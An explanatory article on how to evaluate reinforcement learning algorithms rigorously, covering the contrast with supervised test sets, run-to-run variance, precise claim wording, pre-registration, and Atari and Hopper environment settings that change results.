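# Rigorous evaluation in reinforcement learning: benchmark protocols, the comparison with supervised learning, and what experiments can show

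## What a supervised-learning benchmark provides and why reinforcement learning lacks it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to play video games, control robots and, more recently, train language models. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program learns from examples labeled with the correct answer.

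Supervised learning researchers typically test their methods on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with some held back for a final test. Benchmarks in reinforcement learning usually lack this held-back test, which causes much of the difficulty in judging results in the field.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is one learning program interacting with one *environment*, which is the task or simulator. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions. In many tasks the interaction divides into *episodes*, such as single plays of a game, each beginning from a fresh start. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count for less:

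$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) begins with a small maze. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the return depends only on how many steps the agent takes to reach the goal. The return is roughly 0.85 for about 16 steps and about 0.13 for 200. The agent happened to reach the goal fairly early in its first episode, but took so long in the second that its return was effectively zero. By the end of training it reliably reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps.

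The *algorithm* is the procedure that produces agents. Its *hyperparameters* are settings that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the agent's parameters). An algorithm with every hyperparameter fixed is a *fully specified algorithm*. A *run* is one complete, independent training, which produces one agent. Researchers also call runs "seeds", after the number that initializes each run's random choices. Patterson and colleagues compare this to animal experiments, where the agent is an individual rat, the fully specified algorithm is a subspecies such as the common lab rat, and an algorithm with its hyperparameters still open is a species. One run is not enough to describe a fully specified algorithm, just as one rat's trip through a maze is not enough to describe a subspecies.

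### What a test score estimates

A supervised dataset is a collection of inputs with their correct answers, such as photographs with labels. Researchers fit the model's parameters on one part of it, the training data, compare hyperparameter settings on a second part, the validation data, and set aside a third part, the test data, until the end. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) explains why they separate the data. A model that scores well on its training data may simply have memorised them, and using the test set repeatedly biases the final performance estimate, so researchers should use it only once.

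*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues), a review of evaluation failures across machine learning, calls a dataset plus a metric, such as the share of correct labels, a "learning problem". A learning problem becomes a benchmark when people treat it as an indicator of progress on a broader task, such as image classification. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), a book on why benchmarks work, describes the method as "one simple trick": researchers may do anything with the training set, then rank the models on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows the book's phrase "iron rule" for the convention that a new method must beat the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

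The statistics behind the trick are simple. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the source of the examples and $p$ the probability that a given model labels a new example from $\mathcal{D}$ correctly. Nobody can observe $p$, but the fraction correct on $n$ test examples estimates it. If the test examples are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$, and nobody used them in building the model, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate has standard error $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Take a model that labels 76% of 50,000 test images correctly:

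$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0019, \qquad 1.96 \times 0.0019 \approx 0.0037$$

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 75.6% to 76.4%. It can be calculated from the score and the number of images alone, without knowing how the model works or training it a second time.

### One trained model, or the algorithm behind it

That interval covers one source of uncertainty, which is the luck of which images landed in the test set. Train the same network again from different random starting weights, or on a different sample of photographs, and the result is another model with its own accuracy and its own interval. For a company about to deploy one particular model, the first interval is the right one. For a paper that claims a new training method beats an old one, it answers the wrong question. The quantity of interest there is an average over all the models the method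 could have produced. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write it as

$$R_{\mathcal{P}}(\mathcal{D}, n) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim \mathcal{D}^n}\left[ R\big(\hat{h}(S), \mathcal{D}\big) \right]$$

where $n$ is now the number of examples available for training and tuning, $S$ is one such set of examples, $\hat{h}(S)$ is the model that the whole procedure returns, and $R$ is that model's error on new data. The expectation also runs over the random choices in training and in the search for hyperparameters. With one trained model there is one draw from this distribution, and fifty million test images would not make it two.

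Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, showed that two widely used tests were prone to detect differences between algorithms where none existed. For algorithms that can be run only once, he found only McNemar's test acceptable, which uses the test examples that only one of the two models gets right. For algorithms that can be run ten times, he preferred a procedure that repeatedly re-splits the data and retrains, partly because it directly measures how much the choice of training set matters.

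Reinforcement learning papers usually make claims about algorithms. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that most of the field hopes its techniques will carry over to other problems and is not trying to build superhuman video game players. There are exceptions, such as a controller for one machine, where the single trained policy is the product and the buyer needs a precise measurement of it.

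### What changes when the agent makes its own data

In supervised learning, two competing methods can train on the same examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent generates its training data by acting, and the quality of those data depends on what it has already learned. An agent that finds the goal early gets informative experience early, while one that gets stuck may keep collecting uninformative experience. Two algorithms in the same environment therefore learn from different data, partly because of how they act. A researcher cannot control for this difference, because exploring well is part of what a good algorithm does. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a recorded set of interactions, which restores a common training set, though the direct way to test the resulting policy is still to run it in the environment. The steps within an episode also depend on one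 another, so the binomial formula does not apply to steps as it does to images.

Reinforcement learning often lacks separate test data as well. Castro describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a process that receives an environment, interacts with it and produces a policy. Ideally, an algorithm that does well on one set of environments would also do well on new environments. But on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a suite of Atari 2600 games and the field's best-known benchmark, the usual reported score is the average return per episode *during training*, which is close to reporting accuracy on the training set in supervised learning.

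Testing an agent on the game it trained on is reasonable if the task is to master that one game. There is then no new data to generalise to, and the return the agent collects while it learns is a sensible measure. This becomes a problem when researchers choose hyperparameters on the same games used for the final score, or make claims about games they did not test. Some researchers hold back levels or whole games for the final test.

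Results also differ between runs, because each agent starts from different random weights and sees a different stream of experience. The nearest equivalent of the ImageNet calculation would be to freeze a trained policy and let it play 10,000 evaluation episodes. That gives a narrow interval around the policy's average return, but the interval does not account for differences between policies trained from different seeds. For a claim about the algorithm, $n$ is therefore the number of training runs. Castro's own learning curves for Atari games average five runs, which is fairly ordinary, compared with $n = 50{,}000$ in the ImageNet calculation.

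Patterson and colleagues warn that many standard ideas of machine learning, including the held-out test set, either work differently in reinforcement learning or have no counterpart there. They suspect that much of the field's poor practice comes from mistakenly applying habits from other communities. That seems right for the single-model interval. A researcher trained on image classification has good reason to trust one large test, but in reinforcement learning the same habit leads to many evaluation episodes and few runs.

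### The limits of supervised benchmarks

Supervised benchmarking has flaws that bear on what reinforcement learning should take from it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested the basic assumption behind a test score, that a model will do about as well on new data from the same source. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Most papers had both developed and tested their models on its official validation set of 50,000 images. Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, down to the photo-sharing site and the instructions to the paid labellers. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 63.3%. The confidence interval for the original accuracy ran from 75.8% to 76.5%, so the drop was more than thirty times its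 half-width.

They split the drop into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the errors on the old and new test sets, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are the true error rates on the sources they were drawn from. The first term is the effect of tuning on the old test set, the middle term is the difference between the two sources, and the last is sampling error, at most about one point for 10,000 images. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, with each point gained on the old images corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, because they had the longest history of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and they could almost recover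 the old accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidates.

So the narrow interval was correct, but about an extremely specific source. The order of the models, however, hardly changed. This stability is useful because, as Raschka observes about biased estimates, an error that shifts every model's score by the same amount leaves the ranking intact. Hardt bases his case for benchmarks mainly on rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the essay announcing his book, he notes that statisticians wanted test sets locked away while practitioners put them on the internet, and that rankings nevertheless carried over from one image dataset to another when absolute scores did not. Liao and colleagues likewise found that studies of heavily reused test sets, including more than 100 Kaggle classification competitions, showed little or no overfitting, though they warn that most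 of this evidence concerns classification. Benchmarks have a weaker record for language models. These models train on web text that may contain the test, and Hardt reports that adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can change the order of the top models.

Variation between training runs limits what supervised benchmarks can show, and papers often ignore it. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated the training on five tasks in image analysis, language and biology 200 times for each source of randomness, changing one source at a time. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement. In simulations based on these measurements, comparing one run of each method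 found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time and missed a real, meaningful one about 75% of the time.

One of their results applies almost directly to reinforcement learning. A common design is to tune hyperparameters once and then repeat the training with new initial weights. Even on the task where this worked best, up to a hundred such repetitions gave an estimate no more precise than two complete repeats with fresh tuning, because all hundred depended on the outcome of the same hyperparameter search. Reinforcement learning papers that tune once and report several seeds use a similar design. A new seed there also changes the agent's experience, but all the seeds still share one round of tuning.

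Reinforcement learning may most lack evidence that its rankings of algorithms are stable. Castro compared DQN, the 2015 algorithm that first combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks to play Atari games at a superhuman level, with its successor Rainbow, and found that their order could change with the subset of games. Image classification benchmarks remained useful despite careless use of their test sets because the order of the models held up, but reinforcement learning researchers cannot count on that.

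### What a supervised-style evaluation would require

Where there is no dataset to split, researchers cannot copy the supervised arrangement exactly, but they can still separate training from final evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, keeps this separation by using training to optimise the policy and then evaluating the frozen method on scenarios that played no part in its design. Researchers would write down the environments, the amount of interaction, the tuning rules, the baselines and the number of runs before the final experiment, and not change them afterwards.

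The test must also be one that the method could fail. The textbook's example is a system for managing network traffic. If its designers tuned it on one rush-hour pattern, the final evaluation should use different rush-hour patterns, since rerunning the same pattern with a new random seed checks only whether the training result repeats. New seeds are still useful because they show how much the algorithm's performance varies on the task it was tuned on.

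The claim then has to match the test the researchers ran. Ten new runs on the Atari game Breakout, with hyperparameters tuned on Breakout, support a claim only about that algorithm with those settings on Breakout. Supporting a claim about Atari games in general requires testing on games that weren't used for tuning, and supporting one about reinforcement learning problems in general requires testing on much more than Atari.

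## Stating the claim before running the experiment

Many reinforcement learning papers make a central claim such as "our method outperforms PPO". PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used algorithm from OpenAI. It collects data with the current policy and reuses that data for several updates. It clips its objective to remove the incentive to move the policy far from the one that collected the data.

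Whether one algorithm "outperforms" another can depend on the measure, as PPO's first results show. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game, and counted the games each algorithm won. By average reward per episode over all of training, PPO won 30 games and its closest rival, ACER, won 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. Schulman and colleagues explained that the first measure favours fast learning and the second favours final performance, and they claimed only that PPO did about as well as ACER on Atari.

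A claim that an experiment can support has to settle such choices in advance. The following template has a blank, in italics, for each of them:

> On *these environments*, after *this much interaction*, *algorithm A, with these settings or this rule for choosing them*, scores *this much* higher on *this performance measure* than *algorithm B, with its own settings or rule*, with *this uncertainty* over *this many runs*.

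The Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) focused its 2025 review instructions on whether the evidence supports the claims. Authors list their contributions on a cover page, with context for each, and reviewers judge the paper mainly against that list. One of the organisers' examples of overclaiming is saying that a higher-scoring algorithm learns richer features without having measured the features. They tell reviewers not to complain that a method was tested in too few environments, since no current algorithm is known to be general. They describe claims to be state of the art as "Rarely informative. Rarely true." Senior reviewers also ask whether the work has an audience, so authors can narrow a claim too far.

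### Which algorithm, and what kind of claim

In Patterson and colleagues' comparison with rats, "PPO" on its own is like the name of a species. They call an algorithm that is not fully specified an *unspecified algorithm*. A claim can be about a single agent, a fully specified algorithm or an unspecified algorithm, and each of these needs more evidence than the one before.

Patterson and colleagues give an example from temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that update each prediction using later predictions. Suppose someone adds momentum, an optimiser setting that carries part of each update into the next, and sets it to 0.9. On a small problem built to make such methods fail, the learning diverges with every seed. This is good evidence that the algorithm fails on that problem with momentum of 0.9, but it leaves open what happens at 0.99 or 0.1. To show that the algorithm fails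 whatever the momentum, a researcher would have to test a dense range of values, and even then some untested value might work. Showing that an algorithm *can* succeed takes only one good setting. So when a paper claims that an old method fails where a new one succeeds, the claim about the old method is much harder to support.

Patterson and colleagues also separate demonstrations from scientific studies. A demonstration shows what is possible. They count TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, as a demonstration, along with much early work in robotics. A scientific study tests a hypothesis that could turn out false and controls for other explanations. Both are useful, but problems arise when authors present a demonstration as a study. RLC's organisers similarly remind reviewers that a single run can be enough, depending on the claim. One robot that learns to walk proves that the algorithm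 can produce a walking robot, but gives almost no evidence of how often it will.

Most benchmark papers fall awkwardly between the two. Ranking algorithms on a set of tasks implies that readers with a similar task should use the winner. Patterson and colleagues think it is nearly always impossible to get evidence for such advice, because nobody has defined the range of tasks it is supposed to cover.

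### What the simulator is for

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, argue that researchers must say what a simulator is for as well as name it. Some researchers want to *solve the simulator*. An engineer with a simulation of a planned wastewater plant may want only the best controller for that simulation, and the developers of AlphaGo wanted the best Go player. Others use a simulator as a *proxy* for learning in deployment, for example to develop an algorithm that will learn while operating in a real data centre. In deployment, the agent learns in a single environment that nobody can copy or rewind, and the rewards it collects while learning matter.

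The two purposes call for different experiments, as Vandergrift and colleagues set out:

| | Simulator as a proxy for deployment | Solving the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted interaction | One copy of the environment | Any number of copies; resetting to a chosen state; trying the same action several times from the same state |
| Suitable algorithms | Learning directly from experience (DQN, PPO); planning with a learned model (MuZero); methods that learn their own hyperparameters | All of these, plus versions that learn from many copies at once (parallel PPO, PQN); planning with the simulator itself (AlphaZero); parallel hyperparameter search; resets that help exploration (Go-Explore) or reduce noise |
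| Performance measures | Average return per episode over learning; sample efficiency, meaning how little interaction the agent needs | Expected return of the best policy found; total computation |

The same learning curve can be a success or a failure, depending on the claim being tested. Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO for 50 million steps with 20 seeds, and the return rose, then collapsed. If the goal is to solve the simulator, a researcher could save the best policy before the collapse and keep its score, which was close to that of many leading algorithms. For an agent that has to keep learning in a factory, the collapse would count as a failure.

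An experiment with PQN, a version of Q-learning designed for many parallel environments, shows how a result can mislead a practitioner who reads only the headline. The experiment ran for five million steps with 30 seeds on a miniature version of the Atari game Asterix. With its default 128 copies of the game, PQN learned quickly. With one copy and the other settings unchanged, it did worse because each update drew on far less data. Collecting 4,096 steps before each update corrected this, but PQN still learned much more slowly than with 128 copies. Part of this gap arises because the plot counts one step in all 128 copies as a single step. That is a fair way to show what parallel copies contribute, but a deployed agent would not have them.

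Researchers can also make too little use of a simulator. On Mountain Car, a small task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, Vandergrift and colleagues trained PPO for two million steps with some episodes starting from random states near the goal, then trained it normally for two million more. It ended with a better policy than ordinary PPO. They chose those starting states because they knew where the goal was, so the gain partly reflects their knowledge of the task, but that is no reason to avoid the method when the aim is only to solve the task.

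Even ordinary hyperparameter tuning exploits the simulator, since the researcher resets it for each configuration and discards the bad runs. A deployed agent has to bear the consequences of a bad configuration.

Vandergrift and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that the purpose is not always clear from context, and give the example of Dreamer, an algorithm that learned to play Minecraft. Dreamer builds its own model of the game, which would be a strange choice if the aim were only to solve Minecraft, because it could have planned with the simulator itself. Yet it trained on 64 copies of the game, which no deployed agent could do. Others may prefer to make the fastest progress now and close the gap to deployment later. Vandergrift and colleagues reply that the people who later try to close it will need to know which results depended on the simulator. They also defend the use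 of simulator privileges against those who consider it always bad practice, pointing to what researchers have achieved by solving simulators of Go, poker and chip design. Finally, some may think it obvious that reinforcement learning does worse in deployment. They reply that better algorithms may fix slow learning but will never let an agent create new copies of the real world.

They ask only that researchers declare their intent once and then run an experiment that keeps to it. They acknowledge that the distinction does not cover every case. In *sim-to-real* work, researchers train a policy in a simulator and then move it to a physical system, so training resembles solving a simulator although the purpose lies outside it. For claims of that kind, the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) *instruction for reviewers* treats tests on real hardware as the strongest evidence. It recommends scepticism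 towards strong real-world claims backed only by simulation, but accepts simulation alone where the simulator is realistic and clearly relevant to real robots.

### How the measure can pick the winner

The declared purpose of an experiment largely determines which performance measure to use. The *online return* is the reward the agent collects while it learns, so it reflects any reward lost to exploratory actions. For an *evaluation rollout*, the experimenter pauses learning and runs some episodes with the current policy, usually without exploration. Vandergrift and colleagues compared the two measures for DQN on a miniature Breakout and for SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous control) on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. The rollout curves were smoother and higher in both cases. The gap was fairly small, as they concede, but it would be larger in tasks where a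 single exploratory action can do serious damage.

One example is an agent that learns to dose chemicals in a water treatment plant. The plant pays for every action the agent takes, including exploratory ones, so online return is the relevant measure. Evaluation rollouts in a real plant would also use interaction that should count toward the budget. They make sense if the plan is to stop learning and keep the policy fixed, and a paper that uses them should state that plan.

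A less visible choice is whether to report the last score or the best one. Agarwal and others found that this choice had reversed a published comparison on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent gets only 100,000 steps per game, just under two hours of play. DER, an early entry, was a version of the Rainbow algorithm adapted to small amounts of data. The developers of CURL, a later algorithm, evaluated their agent ten times during training and reported the maximum, which made CURL appear better than DER.

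In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran DER and CURL 100 times on every game and scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. The results strongly favoured DER. When they scored DER by CURL's method, it scored far above the results reported for CURL. Changing the protocol moved the scores by more than the actual difference between the algorithms.

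Reporting the maximum of several evaluations overstates an agent's performance. Suppose an agent's true average score stays at 100 throughout training, and each evaluation has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The average of ten evaluations will be close to 100, but their expected maximum is about 115. The overstatement is larger for noisier agents, so reporting the maximum can favor unstable ones.

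Agarwal and colleagues also argue that training an algorithm $A$ a total of $N$ times and keeping the best result is a different algorithm, $A^N$. This is their reply to a common defence of reporting the best of several runs, that a practitioner could do the same. The best of $N$ runs of $A$ is a single run of $A^N$, so the experimenter still needs several runs of $A^N$ to estimate its performance. The comparator should presumably get its own $N$ attempts too.

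If the goal is to solve a simulator, the performance of the best policy found can still be a suitable measure. The experimenter can save the policy that looked best during training and score it on fresh episodes. Those episodes played no part in choosing the policy, so the choice does not inflate their average score.

### Discount factor and length of the experiment

Most agents learn to maximise a discounted return, while most Atari papers report an undiscounted one. The two can disagree about which policy is better. Take a policy that earns a reward of 1 at step 10 and another that earns 3 at step 150, with no other rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99 their returns are

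$$0.99^{9} \times 1 \approx 0.91, \qquad 0.99^{149} \times 3 \approx 0.67$$

so an agent trained on this objective should prefer the quick reward. Undiscounted, the slow policy wins by 3 to 1.

Castro suggests that a mismatch between the discount factor used in training, $\gamma_{\text{train}}$, and the one used in scoring, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, may even be useful as a kind of test, but he recommends that papers report both. The scoring value is normally 1 on Atari. Competing algorithms may train with different values, but the scoring value must be the same for all of them. Patterson and colleagues likewise treat discounting as a hyperparameter of the agent when the task itself has none, and say that the reported measure should then be undiscounted.

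The length of an experiment needs the same care. The standard Atari experiment lasts 200 million frames, about 38 days of play, while Atari 100k uses 400,000. Castro lists studies that ran for 4 million, 40 million and 100 million frames, and suspects that most of these choices come from computing costs and some arbitrariness. Since the ranking of algorithms can change with the amount of data, he asks researchers to state the length and explain how it fits their research question. According to Patterson and colleagues, an experiment mostly measures early learning if the learning curve is still rising at the end, while a long flat stretch shows final performance. A much longer run can also show whether the agent stays at that level.

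One recommendation is to set the experiment's budget in steps rather than episodes. An agent may spend 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode, while another happens to reach the goal in 100. A plot by episode makes the first agent appear to learn almost immediately, even though it has had about 100 times as much experience.

A claim about Mountain Car is also incomplete without the episode cutoff, the number of steps after which an unfinished episode ends and the agent returns to the start. Early versions had no cutoff, and agents could take a few thousand steps to finish their first episode. A later version stopped them after 200. Patterson and colleagues ran one neural-network algorithm with cutoffs of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter cutoffs made the algorithm look better and more consistent because they hid how badly some runs had got stuck.

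For some purposes, training time is the right unit for comparing algorithms. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with SAC and with TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, on 18 simulated control tasks with six seeds. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned faster per step of interaction, but PPO often reached strong performance in less training time because it collected experience from 2,048 copies of the environment at once. Comparing by time may well be more useful in sim-to-real work, where simulated steps are plentiful and engineers are waiting for results.

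Hamed and colleagues ran SAC and TD-MPC2 in their usual single-environment form and say that parallel versions should come next. Their time plots highlight the best of the six runs while their interaction plots show the mean, so the plots differ in more than their unit. They can claim only that PPO in its common parallel setup often trains in less time than the other two in their default setups. Vandergrift and colleagues suggest giving such variants separate names, such as PPO-v1 and PPO-MultiEnv, which would make it harder to compare with "PPO" without specifying the variant.

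### Rewriting "our method outperforms PPO"

Suppose a laboratory has a new algorithm, X, for robots that must keep learning after installation. Its simulator stands in for the real world, so X and PPO each get one copy of the environment and no resets to chosen states. The laboratory measures online return, averaged over all episodes in the run.

The laboratory then needs a rule for choosing hyperparameters. X's developers want to know how it performs on a new task, so they tune both algorithms on Hopper and Swimmer, trying the same number of configurations for each algorithm, and save HalfCheetah and Walker2d for the test. Each run lasts one million steps, as in the original PPO experiments. Choosing hyperparameters on the reported tasks would instead show how well an algorithm can do with tuning. Schulman and colleagues did this when they set PPO's clipping range by its scores on seven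 simulated robotics tasks, including these four, and then compared PPO with other algorithms on the same kind of task.

The size of the difference is the part that authors most often leave out. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting how large an improvement is, with an interval around it, and they advise against relying on significance tests. With enough runs, any trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and with few runs a real one may not. X needs more computation than PPO, so the laboratory decides in advance which gains would justify the cost, say 500 points of return on HalfCheetah and 300 on Walker2d. With 30 runs as a placeholder, the claim becomes:

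> Over one million steps in one copy of the environment, X collects a higher average undiscounted online return than single-environment PPO, by at least 500 points on HalfCheetah and 300 on Walker2d. On each task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference, from 30 runs of each algorithm, lies entirely above that margin. Both algorithms are tuned in the same way, with hyperparameters chosen from 50 configurations on Hopper and Swimmer.

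This is much clumsier than "our method outperforms PPO", and few people would put it in an abstract, but an experiment can show that it is false. If the interval on Walker2d runs from 100 to 600 points, X probably beats PPO there, but the laboratory has not shown that the gain is worth the computation. If X is worse on Walker2d, the laboratory should report both tasks rather than quietly narrow the claim to HalfCheetah. The claim also doesn't explain why X is better. Castro would rather see authors test hypotheses about that, game by game, than claim superiority.

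### Fixing the claim in writing

A written claim helps only if its author cannot revise it after seeing the results. Some recent papers therefore use *pre-registration*, recording the hypothesis and the analysis before the runs. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a study of learning from comparisons between attempts, pre-registered every main claim with its statistical test, correction for multiple tests and decision rule. It used separate seeds for tuning and evaluation, with ten evaluation seeds by default.

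*StructRL* (2026) tests a method that organises stored experience as a graph. Before each block of runs, the experimenters wrote a text file listing the task, seeds, conditions, budget, measures and decision rule. They also stored the file's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Because they kept the checksum themselves, it cannot prove when they wrote the file. A dated public copy would be stronger evidence.

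They also reported departing from the plan by starting four runs before the previous block had finished, though they had not looked at any results. They later repeated those runs with extra logging and published the repeats. A plan can still be useful when the experiment departs from it, as long as readers can see where it did.

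## Fixing the environment and the code so that others can repeat the result

The algorithm PPO and the environments HalfCheetah and Walker2d each exist as several programs, and the choice among them can change which algorithm wins a comparison.

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything that helps to predict the next one. Papers define their algorithms for an MDP, but experiments run on software, and someone has to decide what in that software counts as the state or the reward. Castro calls this the formalism-implementation gap. He asks authors to state how their benchmark corresponds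 to an MDP and how their code corresponds to the algorithm they describe.

### Atari games, setting by setting

Three layers of software lie between an agent and an Atari game. The emulator, Stella, imitates the console. The ALE passes actions to Stella and returns screens and rewards. A library such as Gymnasium, Dopamine, CleanRL or Stable-Baselines3 then processes both before the agent receives them. Castro goes through the options in the last two layers and shows which part of the MDP each option changes.

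The state the agent receives depends on *frame skip* and *frame stacking*. The usual frame skip is 4, though early ALE work used 5. With a skip of 4, the emulator repeats each action for four frames and gives the agent one image that combines the last two. Frame stacking then joins the latest four of these images into a single input covering about a quarter of a second of play.

The set of actions varies too. The console's joystick has nine positions and a fire button, which makes 18 combinations. By default the ALE offers only those with distinct effects in a given game, which leaves eight in Phoenix. People originally played Pong and Breakout with a paddle that turned smoothly, and the ALE reduces it to three discrete positions.

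The original console starts every game in the same state. Since DQN, most software has begun each episode with a random number of do-nothing actions, up to 30, so that the agent starts from different states. Most software also clips rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same learning rate can be used for every game. The agent then cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from one of 1,000, although the reported score counts both in full.

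The libraries differ in when they end an episode by default. In games with several lives, an episode can end at each lost life or only when the game is over. Castro found that ending at a lost life is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Dopamine does not include PPO, so a laboratory might well build its new algorithm in Dopamine and take its PPO baseline from CleanRL. If it kept the defaults, the two agents would train on different tasks.

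Castro tested how much these choices matter by training DQN in Dopamine on Atari-5, five games that other researchers chose to predict results on the full suite. He varied frame skip and frame stacking, and also compared the full and reduced action sets, and episodes that do and do not end at a lost life. A paper could describe any of these configurations as "DQN on Atari", yet each setting had a large effect on performance. He reports learning curves from five seeds per configuration, which is enough for only a rough idea of the size of the effects.

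### Why the screen is not the state

Frame stacking matters because one screen is not a complete state. A single screen of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so it is not enough to predict the next screen. Castro concludes that the ALE is better described as a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the true state. The console's memory holds the true state, and the screen is the observation.

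The best policy in an MDP needs only the current state, but in a partially observable MDP it may need the history, and frame stacking supplies a short part of that. The DQN paper treated the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state, which is correct in theory, but its agent saw only the last few images. Reward clipping also hides some information. Castro thinks the mismatch may matter most for methods that learn a model of the environment, especially where their theory assumes that the agent sees the true state.

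### Memorised games and sticky actions

The Atari emulator Stella is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start nearly always produce the same game. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with an algorithm they called the Brute. It stores the histories it has tried in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally tries a random action. In a deterministic game, trying an action once is enough to learn exactly what it leads to.

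Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN on five games, after 50 million frames of training. They then repeated the comparison with *sticky actions*, a setting they had added to the ALE. The environment carries out the agent's chosen action $a$ with probability $1-\varsigma$ and otherwise repeats the action it executed on the previous frame:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

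They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. The scores are averages over the last 100 training episodes:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

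The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but with them its scores collapsed on every game. Each change of action then has a 75% chance of taking effect on time, so if a memorised sequence depends on 20 precisely timed changes, the chance that all of them do is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. An agent that responds to the screen loses much less. The environment draws again on every frame whether to apply the new action, so the action takes effect within the four frames of one skip more than 99% of the time.

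Random do-nothing actions at the start of an episode are a weaker defence, because everything after them remains deterministic. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well, and that in Freeway the extra actions have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but it can ruin a good policy. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can avoid this by choosing to do nothing before it lands near the edge.

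Sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 are now the ALE's default. Across 60 games, Machado and colleagues saw lower scores than in earlier work only on Breakout, Gopher and Pong, but the drop can be large. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained several groups of DQN agents on Breakout for 20 million steps. The groups without sticky actions ended with average scores between 109 and 147, while the group with them averaged 29. That group also explored less and had a slightly different final test, so sticky actions may not account for the whole gap. Even so, a Breakout score is hard to interpret unless the paper states its sticky-action setting.

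### Two robots called Hopper

Two separately written environments can also share a name. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, and researchers commonly use either the version in OpenAI Gym or the one in the DeepMind Control Suite. Both use the MuJoCo physics simulator. In Gym, the agent receives a bonus for staying upright, another for moving forward, and a small penalty for large torques, and the episode ends if the robot falls. In the Control Suite, the robot has an extra joint in its torso, the reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the episode continues for 1,000 steps even if the robot is lying on the ground and receiving no reward.

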